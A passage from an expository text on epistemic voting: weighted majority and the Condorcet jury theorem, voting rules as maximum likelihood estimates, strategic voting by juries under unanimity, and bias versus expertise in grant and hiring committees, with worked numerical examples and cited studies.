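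With natural logarithms, a competence of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.405, and 0.9 gives 2.197. A doctor who votes by tossing a coin gets 0. A doctor who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.847, so the group should count that doctor's vote as a vote for the opposite plan. Background knowledge is added in the same way. If nine in ten patients with these symptoms respond to plan a, that adds 2.197 to the total for a, provided the doctors haven't already allowed for it in their votes.

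In Mulligan's example each resident has a weight of 0.847 and the specialist has 1.73. The residents' combined weight is 1.69, less than the specialist's, so the group does best if the specialist decides alone. But this saves only three more patients in every thousand than majority voting does. The majority is right if both residents are right (probability 0.49) or if the specialist and exactly one resident are (0.42 × 0.85 = 0.357). The total is 0.847, which matches a resident's weight only by coincidence, while the specialist alone is right with probability 0.85. The two rules differ only when both residents oppose the specialist, which happens with 15% of patients, and the specialist is right in 51% of those cases.

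Adding two residents with equal votes has made the decision slightly worse, so Condorcet's conclusion that larger groups do better can fail when members differ in competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard such differences as the main threat to that conclusion.

In other groups the best rule lies between majority voting and rule by experts. Young imagines a central bank with five members who want to keep inflation on target. Two strong members have been right 90% of the time, and three weaker members 60% of the time. A strong member's vote should count about 5.4 times as much as a weaker member's. The two strong members therefore decide when they agree, and the other three decide by majority when the strong members split. This rule is right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927, compared with 0.877 for simple majority voting among the five and 0.90 for one strong member alone, so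 the weaker members' votes are worth counting.

### Why the overruled doctors have no complaint

If a group of friends always let Ann choose the restaurant, Bill and Cath could fairly object, because the procedure gives no weight to how their own evenings go. A resident's vote is evidence about the patient, and the resident is no worse off if the group sets it aside. Mulligan says that a resident who complained of unfairness would be irrational, given the goal of saving the patient, and immoral, because making the procedure "fairer" would put the patient at greater risk. Mulligan also thinks that most political disputes are more like the doctors' case than the friends'.

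This seems right about fairness to the doctors. A resident may still object on the patient's behalf that the group has overrated the specialist. That complaint is about accuracy, and the group ought to answer it with evidence.

Mulligan's example is also simpler than many medical decisions, because exactly one plan works and nothing else matters. If one plan instead offered a better chance of survival and the other a better chance of keeping the patient's voice, the doctors could still estimate both chances. But how much the voice is worth to the patient is a private value, and the patient is the one to report it.

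### More than two treatments

With three or more options, a voter can be right less than half the time and still help the group choose correctly. List and Goodin proved that Condorcet's result extends to plurality voting if votes are independent and each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Under these conditions, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter has a 0.40 probability of choosing the correct option and probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 of choosing the two wrong ones, the correct option wins with probability 0.605 among 51 voters and 0.965 among 1,001.

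A large group of doctors can reliably choose the wrong treatment even if each of them does better than a random guess. Suppose each doctor picks the best of three treatments 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but picks a fashionable treatment that doesn't work 45% of the time. By the same theorem, the fashionable treatment becomes almost certain to win as more doctors vote.

List and Goodin also compared plurality with four rules that use full rankings. When each of 51 voters has a 0.40 probability of favouring the correct option and a 0.30 probability of favouring each of two others, plurality finds the correct option with probability 0.666. The Borda count reaches 0.760, and the Coombs system, which repeatedly removes the option that most voters rank last, reaches 0.775. With better voters (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10), all five rules exceed 0.98. List and Goodin conclude that the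 differences are small enough to let people choose a rule on grounds of fairness. That is reasonable for an electorate of thousands, but a panel of 51 doctors with mediocre judgment would be about ten percentage points less likely to choose the correct treatment if it asked only for first choices.

### Voting rules as estimates

The log-odds weights come from *maximum likelihood estimation*. This method starts with a noise model, which gives the probability of each possible ballot for each possible correct answer. The estimate is the answer under which the actual ballots would have been most probable.

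In Condorcet's noise model for several options, each voter ranks the better of any two options first with the same probability p > ½, independently for every pair. Young applies the model to 60 voters who want to know which policy reduces crime most per dollar. Hiring more police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. At least one of these majorities must be wrong, because the policies' real effects cannot go round in a circle. The friends' majority preferences did go round in a circle, but nobody had made a mistake.

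To find the likeliest ranking, count how many of the 180 pairwise judgments agree with each one. If s of them agree, the probability of the ballots is proportional to

p^s × (1 − p)^(180 − s)

which is largest when s is largest, whatever p is. Police, then sentences, then training has the support of 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 judgments. Sentences, then training, then police has 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, the most of any ranking. If p is 0.6, that ranking makes the ballots about five times as probable as the first. Choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgments is now known as Kemeny's rule, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959. Condorcet had solved the problem for three options. Young solved it for any number and showed that the answer was Kemeny's rule.

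The most likely ranking does not always start with the option most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, observes that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option. An example Condorcet used against Borda is a good test case. Among 81 voters, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and beats Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Peter wins both of his head-to-head contests, but Paul has the higher Borda score, 109 to 101. Condorcet thought this absurd, because in his view votes about Jack should not affect the choice between Peter and Paul.

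If the ballots are estimates, however, those votes are evidence. When voters are only slightly better than chance, Peter's one-vote win over Paul is very weak evidence that Peter is better, and Paul's much better result against Jack suggests that Paul is the stronger candidate. In Condorcet's noise model, Paul is more likely than Peter to be the best candidate if voters' accuracy p is below about 0.515, and less likely if it is above that.

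Conitzer and Sandholm reversed the problem by starting with existing voting rules and asking whether any noise model would make each one a maximum likelihood estimate. They required votes to be independent given the correct answer, with the same pattern of error for every voter. Without independence the question is trivial, because one can always design a noise model in which the rule always picks the correct answer.

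Every scoring rule passes, both for estimating the winner and for estimating the whole ranking. For the winner, let the probability that a voter puts the best option in a given place be proportional to 2 raised to the number of points for that place. Multiplying these probabilities over all the voters gives 2 raised to the option's total score, so the highest score is the best estimate. With three options, the chances that a voter puts the best option first, second or last are then in these proportions:

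| Rule | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Borda | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Veto | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The plurality model fits voters who often recognise the best option but, when they don't, are as likely to rank it last as second. Borda's model looks more plausible for doctors with relevant training.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove their negative results with a simple lemma. If a rule gives the same answer for two separate groups of voters but a different answer when the groups vote together, it can't be a maximum likelihood estimate. The probability of all the ballots is the product of the probabilities of each group's ballots, so an answer that makes each group's ballots most probable also makes the combined ballots most probable.

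The single transferable vote fails this test for winners. It removes the option with the fewest first places, passes those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeats. Suppose that at one hospital six doctors rank the treatments b, a, c, four rank them a, b, c, and three rank them c, a, b. The rule removes c, and a then beats b by seven to six. A second hospital has the same votes with b and c swapped, so a wins there too. If the 26 doctors vote together, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so the rule removes a first.

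The single transferable vote does work as an estimate of a whole ranking. If two groups produce the same ranking under it, the same option has the fewest first places in both groups, and therefore in the two combined. The same holds after each elimination. The Bucklin rule fails as an estimate of either the best option or the whole ranking. It counts voters' top choices, then their top two, then their top three, until more than half of the voters have included the same option. In one example, groups of three and four voters each produce the ranking a, b, c, d, e, but together they put b first. Copeland also fails, although it gave the strongest guarantee when public-spirited voters faced a long list of options.

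Plurality gives the best estimate of the winner under some noise model, while the single transferable vote does not do so under any. The single transferable vote can still do better, because voters may not make the errors that plurality's model assumes. In List and Goodin's comparison, the single transferable vote (which they call the Hare system) found the correct option with probability 0.737, compared with 0.666 for plurality.

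### When the doctors share a mistake

All the calculations so far assume that the voters' errors are independent. But doctors usually look at the same scan and laboratory results, and if these are misleading, they mislead everybody. Dietrich and List (2004) analysed this situation in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They call evidence misleading if even an ideal interpreter would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adding voters makes the group more likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal interpreter would, but it does not improve the evidence.

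Let q be the probability that the scan is not misleading, and M the probability that a majority of the doctors read it as an ideal observer would. The majority is then right with probability

q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

where the second part covers groups that misread a misleading scan and so happen to be right. Suppose q is 0.9 and each doctor has a 0.8 chance of reading the scan correctly. A single doctor is right with probability 0.74. The table compares such doctors with others who are also right 74% of the time but make independent errors.

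| Number of doctors | One shared scan | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.832 |
| 11 | 0.891 | 0.959 |
| Very many | approaches 0.90 | approaches 1 |

The shared scan makes little difference with three doctors, but with a large panel it removes most of the benefit of adding more people. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* notes that in the extreme case, where every voter follows the same signal, the majority is exactly as reliable as one voter, however many people vote.

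A secret ballot doesn't solve the problem, because voters can share a source of error without influencing each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus. If something in the patient's physiology upsets the test, all the results may be wrong together. Considering only patients with misleading scans might make the doctors' readings independent, but the doctors are usually wrong about those patients, so the competence assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the two assumptions almost never hold together for realistic decisions. The theorem they prefer requires only that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally unhelpful ones. Larger groups are still more reliable under this theorem, but their accuracy levels off below certainty.

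Doctors who discuss a case before voting have more evidence in common, so their errors become more alike, but each of them also knows more. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect that discussion usually improves each person's judgment, though groups sometimes spread a misleading piece of evidence or follow a bad leader.

Hawthorne argues that debate does no harm as long as each person then votes on their own judgment, but that voting in blocks is much more damaging. Nine independent doctors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.90. If five of them agree to vote as their head of department does, the head always decides the result, and the probability falls to 0.70.

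### When nobody knows who the better doctors are

The log-odds weights are optimal if the competences are the true ones, but a hospital has to estimate them. *Towards Group Learning (2022)* models judges who assess experts and are themselves fallible. A judge with competence p_j estimates the competence of an expert with competence p_e as

p_j × p_e + (1 − p_j) × (1 − p_e)

which is the probability that the two of them agree. A judge who is no better than a coin toss would rate every expert at 0.5. Suppose that someone who is right 80% of the time assesses Mulligan's doctors. The specialist's 0.85 becomes 0.71 and the residents' 0.70 becomes 0.62. The weights are then 0.895 for the specialist and 0.490 for each resident, so the residents can outvote the specialist, and the hospital uses majority voting when it should have let the specialist decide.

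That mistake gives the wrong treatment to only three more patients in a thousand, but other mistakes affect more. The specialist should decide alone only if the specialist's competence is above about 0.845. A doctor who has been right in 17 of 20 cases has a record of 85%, but the doctor's true competence could easily be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.95. If it is 0.75, majority voting is right with probability 0.805, and deferring to the specialist gives the wrong treatment to more than five extra patients in a hundred. If it is 0.95, majority voting is right with probability 0.889 and gives the wrong treatment to about six more patients in a hundred than deferring would. The record is also difficult to collect, since doctors rarely find out what would have happened under the treatment they rejected.

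In large groups, errors in the weights given to votes can matter less. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) supposes that each voter's weight reflects competence plus a random error, and finds that such weights can correct for almost any pattern of incompetence among the voters. This result depends on the errors being random, so it doesn't apply to a hospital whose staff consistently mistake confidence for skill.

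## A criminal jury: one fact, different weights on the two mistakes

For Mulligan's doctors, the same patient dies whichever mistake they make, so they only have to work out which plan is right. A criminal jury also faces a single question of fact, whether the defendant did it, but its two possible mistakes, convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one, may not be equally bad. Jurors who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about the verdict because they weigh these mistakes differently.

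### How much doubt is reasonable

Let c_i be the cost that juror i attaches to convicting an innocent person, and d_i the cost of freeing a guilty one. A correct verdict costs nothing. If the juror thinks the defendant is guilty with probability P, a conviction has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c_i and an acquittal has an expected cost of P × d_i. Conviction is the better choice when

P > q_i, where q_i = c_i/(c_i + d_i)

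The threshold q_i is the juror's standard of reasonable doubt, and it depends only on how bad the juror thinks one mistake is relative to the other. A juror who thinks they are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* interprets this as a higher penalty for convicting the innocent. If a juror thinks convicting an innocent person is 10 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.99.

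Suppose each of twelve jurors has one piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time, the errors are independent, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. The jurors share all their evidence, and seven pieces point to guilt and five to innocence. The odds of guilt are then 4² to 1, or 16 to 1, so P is 0.94. A juror with a threshold of 0.91 votes to convict and a juror with a threshold of 0.99 votes to acquit, although both agree that P is 0.94.

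The jurors disagree about value, but neither has anything personal to gain or lose. They care about innocent defendants and the public, whoever these people are, so both aims are agent-neutral by Nagel's test. Unlike the utilitarian and the egalitarian with their town budgets, the jurors would agree if they knew whether the defendant did it. Their different thresholds matter only while the evidence is incomplete, and they matter less as it accumulates. If the evidence had split eight to four, the odds would have been 256 to 1 and both jurors would have convicted.

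A vote to acquit can therefore mean either that the juror found the evidence weak or that the juror has a strict standard of proof, and the ballot doesn't show which. Researchers have estimated the thresholds of judges and central bankers from long voting records, but a jury disbands after one case, so its members leave no such record.

### Why a juror might vote against the evidence

Even when jurors have the same preferences and all want the correct verdict, it can be irrational for each to vote as their own evidence suggests. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) shows this with a model in which honest voting by everybody is not a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies such that nobody can do better by changing only their own.

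A vote is pivotal when it decides the verdict, and the fact that it is pivotal is itself evidence about guilt. Take three jurors who each have a threshold of 0.5 and a private piece of evidence that is right two times in three. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and the jury convicts only if all three vote guilty. One juror's evidence points to innocence, which alone makes the probability of guilt 1/3. But this juror's vote is pivotal only if both of the others vote guilty. If they are voting honestly, two pieces of evidence then point to guilt and one to innocence, so the probability of guilt is 2/3. That is above the threshold, so the juror should vote guilty.

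If all three reason like this, they always vote guilty and convict everybody. Their votes then contain no information, and each juror would do better to go back to following the evidence. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors whose evidence points to guilt always vote guilty, and those whose evidence points to innocence vote guilty with some probability s. A juror then votes guilty with probability (2 + s)/3 if the defendant is guilty and (1 + 2s)/3 if the defendant is innocent. For a juror with evidence of innocence to be willing to vote either way, the two guilty votes from the others must exactly offset that evidence:

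((2 + s)/(1 + 2s))² × ½ = 1

which gives s = 0.32.

| Three jurors, evidence right two times in three | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants freed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes honestly | 4% | 70% |
| Unanimity, equilibrium | 16% | 54% |
| Majority, everyone votes honestly | 26% | 26% |

The problem can arise under majority rule too. Suppose a juror's evidence points to guilt for 90% of guilty defendants, but also for 40% of innocent ones. A juror whose evidence points to guilt puts the probability of guilt at 0.69. In a jury of three that decides by majority, this juror's vote matters only if the others split, in which case two pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence. Each arrangement of that evidence among the jurors has probability 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.096 if the defendant is innocent, so the juror should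 vote not guilty. The best rule for honest voters here is unanimity. Austen-Smith and Banks show more generally that when jurors are equally competent, honest voting is an equilibrium only if the rule is the one that would be best for honest voters.

A juror who votes against the evidence in these examples is serving the aim that all the jurors share, not acting selfishly. The argument assumes that jurors care about the verdict and not about their own part in it. Some may feel that they must never vote to convict a person they believe to be innocent, even if the vote would make a correct verdict more likely. That is an agent-relative aim, like the rule against coercion in Parfit's example. Such a juror has no reason to think about pivotal votes. According to Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Timothy Feddersen, one of the economists who developed the theory, later studied the effect of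 ethically minded voters.

### Can unanimity convict more innocent people?

The usual defence of unanimity is that it protects the innocent. Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that if jurors vote strategically, it can do the opposite. In one of their cases there are twelve jurors, each with evidence that is right 80% of the time and a threshold of 0.9. Their formulas give these results:

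| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants freed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.39% | 2% |
| 10 of 12 | 0.45% | 25% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.69% | 65% |

Of these rules, unanimity gives the highest rate of wrong verdicts for both innocent and guilty defendants. When seven votes are enough to convict, honest voting is an equilibrium. Under unanimity, a juror whose evidence points to innocence votes guilty 58% of the time, because the vote matters only if the other eleven jurors voted guilty.

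If all twelve jurors voted honestly, a unanimity rule would convict only about four in a billion innocent defendants, though it would also free 93% of the guilty. But honest voting would be rational only for jurors who thought convicting an innocent person was more than a million times as bad as freeing a guilty one, because eleven pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence put the odds of guilt at 4¹⁰ to 1.

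Under unanimity, adding jurors doesn't help, because a pivotal juror can then infer more from the others' votes, which makes each juror more willing to ignore evidence of innocence. With these figures, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches 0.84% as the jury grows, whereas under any rule that requires a fixed smaller fraction of the votes it approaches zero. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the "Jury Paradox".

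The absolute numbers are small, however, and the result depends on strong assumptions. Jurors in the model don't talk to each other, a single not-guilty vote acquits the defendant, and every juror works out what a pivotal vote implies. Later writers have questioned all three assumptions.

### What a shared aim guarantees

Andrew McLennan (1998) showed that strategic voting threatens Condorcet's conclusion less than it might seem. Suppose the jurors agree on how bad each of the two mistakes is, and choose the voting plan with the lowest expected loss under their voting rule. If one juror could lower that loss by voting differently, the change would lower it for everybody, so the plan would not have been the best one. The best plan for the group is therefore always an equilibrium.

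This remains true if the jurors can't assign each other different roles and must all follow the same plan. If one juror could gain by departing from it, the group could gain by having everyone make the same departure with some small probability.

Honest voting is one of the available plans, so the best equilibrium is at least as accurate as honest voting when the two mistakes are equally bad. Large majorities can therefore still be reliable when honest voting is not rational. But McLennan's result does not make every voting rule good. In the three-juror example, if half of the defendants are guilty, the unanimous jury in equilibrium is wrong in 35% of cases, compared with 33% for a single juror and 26% for a majority of the three.

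The proof also depends on the jurors having the same threshold. If one juror's threshold is 0.91 and another's is 0.99, the plan that is best for one may not be best for the other, who may then have a reason to depart from it.

### Hung juries and straw polls

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, separately added two features of real trials to the model: the possibility of a mistrial and communication between jurors. With either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoids mistakes better than any other rule.

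The mistrial matters because a lone dissenter on a real jury usually can't acquit the defendant. In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it is hung (Povilonis 2026, *Nonunanimous Aquittals*). Only Oregon allows ten of twelve jurors to acquit.

A juror under such a rule can be pivotal in two ways. If all the others vote guilty, a vote of not guilty turns a conviction into a mistrial. If all the others vote not guilty, a vote of guilty turns an acquittal into a mistrial. Take the three jurors from before, let a wrong verdict cost 1 and let a mistrial cost h. In every 27 cases where a juror's evidence points to innocence, there are on average:

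- 6 cases where both of the others vote guilty, in which 4 defendants are guilty and 2 are innocent
- 9 cases where both of the others vote not guilty, in which 1 defendant is guilty and 8 are innocent
- 12 cases where the others split, so the jury is hung whatever this juror does

In the first 15 of these cases, voting guilty gives a loss of 2 + 9h and voting not guilty gives a loss of 1 + 6h, where h is the loss from a mistrial. The honest vote, not guilty, is therefore better whatever the size of h. Honesty is also better for a juror whose evidence points to guilt, again whatever the size of h.

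If a new jury with new evidence tries the case after every mistrial, the final verdict is wrong in one case in nine, compared with about one in four for a single jury deciding by majority. But the state would need three trials on average to reach a verdict. Jurors may also vote for a verdict they doubt to avoid a mistrial. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal Voting*, found signs of this in court data from Louisiana, which accepted nonunanimous verdicts until the Supreme Court outlawed them in 2020. Jurors whose votes could tip the decision tended to vote in ways that prevented a hung jury.

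Suppose instead that the jurors hold a straw poll to share their evidence before voting. If they are honest in the poll, they all end up with the same probability of guilt, and they vote differently only if their thresholds lie on different sides of it. Take three jurors whose evidence is right 80% of the time. If all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, its probability is 0.98, and if only two do, it is 0.80. Jurors with thresholds of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 would all convict in either case and acquit otherwise. None of them has a reason to lie in the poll, because a lie could only change the verdict to one they all think worse. Since they all vote the same way, any voting rule would produce the same verdict.

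Now suppose the third juror has a threshold of 0.9. Two pieces of evidence of guilt against one of innocence will no longer persuade this juror to convict, and under unanimity the others can't convict without this juror's vote. A lenient juror whose own evidence points to innocence can get around this by claiming that it points to guilt. If the other two have evidence of guilt, the strict juror will think all three pieces agree and vote to convict. Under majority rule, the strict juror has a reason to lie instead. If this juror has evidence of guilt and the others' evidence is split, claiming to have evidence of innocence prevents a conviction that the two lenient jurors would have voted for.

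A difference in values can therefore spoil the discussion of a question of fact, even though everybody wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. Later work has found that this does not always happen. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show that uncertainty about each other's thresholds can help people share their evidence fully, but not under unanimity, where full sharing requires that they all know they have the same preferences. Feddersen told Chen that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, changed the model to account for how consistent the pieces of evidence are with each other. In their version, members can in many cases share everything and then vote honestly, even if they might still disagree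 afterwards.

### Juries in the laboratory

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) tested the theory with jars of coloured balls in place of defendants. The experimenters picked a red or a blue jar at random, and each player privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. Juries of three or six then voted on the colour. Under unanimity, the jury chose red only if everybody voted red, so red corresponded to a guilty verdict.

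Players who saw a blue ball voted red 36% of the time in juries of three and 48% in juries of six. This is strong evidence against the assumption that people simply vote as their evidence suggests. In juries that held a straw poll first, most members revealed the colour they had seen.

Çelebi and Penczynski (2023), in *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 96 students at the University of Mannheim and also recorded their reasoning. A team of two played each juror. Both partners saw the same ball, which matched the jar two times in three. Each sent the other a suggested vote with a written explanation before making a final choice. Each player earned €2 if the jury was right and €0.20 if it was wrong.

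| Under unanimity | Guarnaschelli and colleagues: theory | Observed | Çelebi and Penczynski: theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted guilty on evidence of innocence, 3 jurors | 31% | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Voted guilty on evidence of innocence, 6 jurors | 65% | 48% | 66% | 36% |
| Innocent convicted, 3 jurors | 14% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Innocent convicted, 6 jurors | 19% | 3% | 21% | 2% |
| Guilty freed, 3 jurors | 50% | 53% | 54% | 57% |
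| Guilty freed, 6 jurors | 48% | 73% | 52% | 86% |

The theory does well for three jurors and badly for six. It predicts that jurors in the larger jury will vote strategically much more often, but they did so only a little more often. One honest vote of not guilty is enough to acquit, so the larger juries convicted very few innocent defendants and freed most of the guilty ones. Six honest voters who needed four votes to convict would have convicted 7% of the innocent defendants in the 2000 experiment, so unanimity did protect the innocent there. (The error rates for the Mannheim juries are calculations from the average votes, because the final decision of a team was not always the one that a given player had suggested.)

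The written messages help to explain why. Two research assistants sorted them by how many steps of reasoning they contained. About half of the players followed their own ball. Another 29% assumed that the others would do the same and so voted red whatever they saw. One of them wrote that "if any other is taking blue, it'll be blue anyways". About a fifth gave no relevant reason, and hardly anybody went further and considered what to do if the others were voting strategically. Players reasoned less far in juries of six than in juries of three, which the paper attributes to the greater complexity of the larger game. Some votes for red after a blue ball were random guesses or slips. Without them, the rate of such votes in the Mannheim juries falls from 32% to 20% for three jurors and from 36% to 22% for six.

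Real jurors probably think strategically less often than these players, 45% of whom had some training in game theory. Jurors also hear the same witnesses and talk for hours or days before they decide. In both experiments the two kinds of mistake cost the players the same amount, so every player had a threshold of 0.5. The experiments therefore show how people with identical aims handle a pivotal vote, but not how a juror who would free ten guilty people to save one innocent person interacts with a juror who would not.

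## Hiring committees and grant panels: estimating merit with a stake in the result

Jurors have normally never met the defendant, but members of a hiring committee or grant panel have often taught the candidates, written papers with them or competed with them for money, and may end up working next door to the person they choose. A selection committee is still the usual example of joint estimation, because the university appoints its members to find the best candidate, and most of the people who gain from a good choice (students, patients, taxpayers) are not in the room. A member who was outvoted last time has no claim to choose the next professor, whereas friends who eat out together every week can reasonably take turns choosing the restaurant.

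Institutions have rules meant to keep reviewers' own interests out of their judgments. The European Science Foundation (ESF 2025) asks its reviewers to exercise their judgment independently of any interests that might interfere with it. Ontario Tech University defines a conflict of interest, for its internal reviewers, as a clash between their duty to act in the university's interests and their own personal, professional or financial ones. Such rules make sense only if reviewers are supposed to estimate merit. If they were supposed to report their own interests, as friends do when they vote on a restaurant, those interests would not interfere with the task.

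### How members' own aims get in

The clearest case of a stake in the result is a committee member whose own student has applied. "That my student gets the job" is an agent-relative aim by Nagel's test. Two supervisors on the same committee who both have this aim want different results, like Cullity's two parents.

A member's preference for their own field is harder to classify. "My field should get more of the money" is agent-relative, but "the important questions are in neurotoxicology" is not, since anybody could believe it and it may be true. People tend to believe it about whatever they work on. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, quote the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that it is "merely human nature" to overrate one's own type of research.

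Judging future colleagues raises a similar problem. An employer wants people who work well together, so a member who scores a candidate down as quarrelsome may be giving useful evidence. But the member may also want to avoid a rival who would outshine them. For *Threats to grant peer review*, Sims Gould, Lasinsky and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 grant panel members and found that reputations and relationships helped to separate applications of similar strength.

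### Bias and knowledge in the same person

The people with the strongest reasons to favour a candidate often know the candidate's work best. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, models this with one reviewer who advises a committee on one grant application. If the committee funds the application, its payoff is the application's true quality, Q. If the committee rejects it, the payoff is U, the value of the committee's alternative, which is higher than the quality of an average application.

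A reviewer from another area wants exactly what the committee wants but has only a vague idea of Q. A reviewer from the applicant's own area has a better idea of Q and also gets a private benefit B if the application succeeds:

reviewer's payoff from funding = Q + B

This reviewer recommends funding when the expected quality is above U − B, whereas the committee wants it to be above U. U is a shared value and B is a private one, but the committee receives only a yes or a no.

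Some invented numbers show how the two effects compare. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, U is 6, and the insider can see Q exactly. With B = 2, the insider recommends everything above 4. Those applications have an average quality of 7, so the committee should follow the advice, even though it will fund some work that it ought to have rejected. Compared with rejecting everything, it gains 0.6 points per application on average. More generally the gain is

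0.8 − B²/20

An unbiased outsider who can tell only whether Q is above or below 5 would give the committee a gain of 0.75. The insider is therefore the better adviser if B is below 1 and the worse one if B is above 1. If B is above 4, the committee should ignore the insider. Li proves that a cut-off above which the insider should be ignored exists in general, but we need data to find out where it lies and whether real committees are near it.

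### Five members and two candidates

Five members of a committee score two candidates out of 10.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Candidate B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7.0 | 6 |

Suppose first that the members use their scores to report their interests. The five share an office, A and B are two artists who could paint a mural in it, and each score is how much that person would enjoy the result. Each of the first four members would enjoy A's mural one point more than B's, and the fifth would enjoy B's four points more than A's, so the options really are tied. The 10 is a strong preference and counts in full. Using the median would ignore that one person cares much more than the others. Excluding the fifth member for having a stake would be absurd, because the group is adding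 up stakes.

Suppose that A and B have applied for a job and the scores are estimates of merit. If all five members are equally accurate, unbiased and independent, and their errors follow the normal curve, then the mean is the best estimate and the candidates are still tied. But suppose the fifth member knows B's work much better than the others do, so that the typical error in the fifth member's score for B is 1 point, and in every other score 2 points. The best weight for a score is proportional to one over the square of its typical error, which plays the same part as the log-odds weights did for the doctors' votes. The fifth member's 10 then weighs as much as the other four scores for B combined. Those four scores have a mean of 6.25, so B's estimated merit is (10 + 6.25)/2, or about 8.1, compared with 7.0 for A.

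On the other hand, the 10 may be pure favouritism and contain no information about B. The committee should then drop it, which leaves B with 6.25. If k is the probability that the 10 comes from knowledge, given everything the committee knows about the fifth member, B's expected merit is

8.125k + 6.25(1 − k)

which is above 7 when k is above 0.4. The fifth member may also have both the knowledge and a loyalty that adds b points to B's score. In that case B is still the better choice as long as b is less than 2.25.

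Committees use several rules for such cases, and in this example they disagree:

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five scores | 7.0 | 7.0 | Tie |
| Median | 7 | 6 | A |
| Mean without each candidate's highest and lowest score | 7.0 | 6.3 | A |
| Fifth member scores neither candidate | 7.25 | 6.25 | A |
| Fifth member scores A but not B | 7.0 | 6.25 | A |
| Fifth member's score for B weighs as much as the other four | 7.0 | 8.1 | B |

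Most of the rules that protect against favouritism choose A, and they would do so even if the fifth member were right.

### Evidence from real committees

Li tested the model on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists judge grant applications. A committee has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Up to three members read each application closely. After a discussion, the whole committee votes anonymously, and NIH averages the votes.

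Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would mislead. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence. To measure the quality of both funded and unfunded applications, Li looked for papers on the proposed work that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them. There were many such papers because many scientists apply when the research is nearly finished.

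Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member was related to the applicant, with a correlation more than 50% higher. Li estimated that treating these applicants as if they were unrelated, which would remove both the bias and the knowledge, would lower the quality of the research that NIH funds by 2 to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

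That net effect is small, and quality here means publications and citations, which come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. The data also leave out people who never apply, and Li said in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a clubby field may put off newcomers who have no connections in it.

Zinovyeva and Bagues studied closer ties. From 2002 to 2006, Spanish academics who wanted to become associate or full professors had to pass a national exam, with about ten candidates for each place. Officials chose each seven-member committee by lottery from the eligible professors in the discipline. Luck decided whether a candidate faced a friend, so the comparison holds even if connected candidates were better than the others. The study covers 967 exams and more than 30,000 applications.

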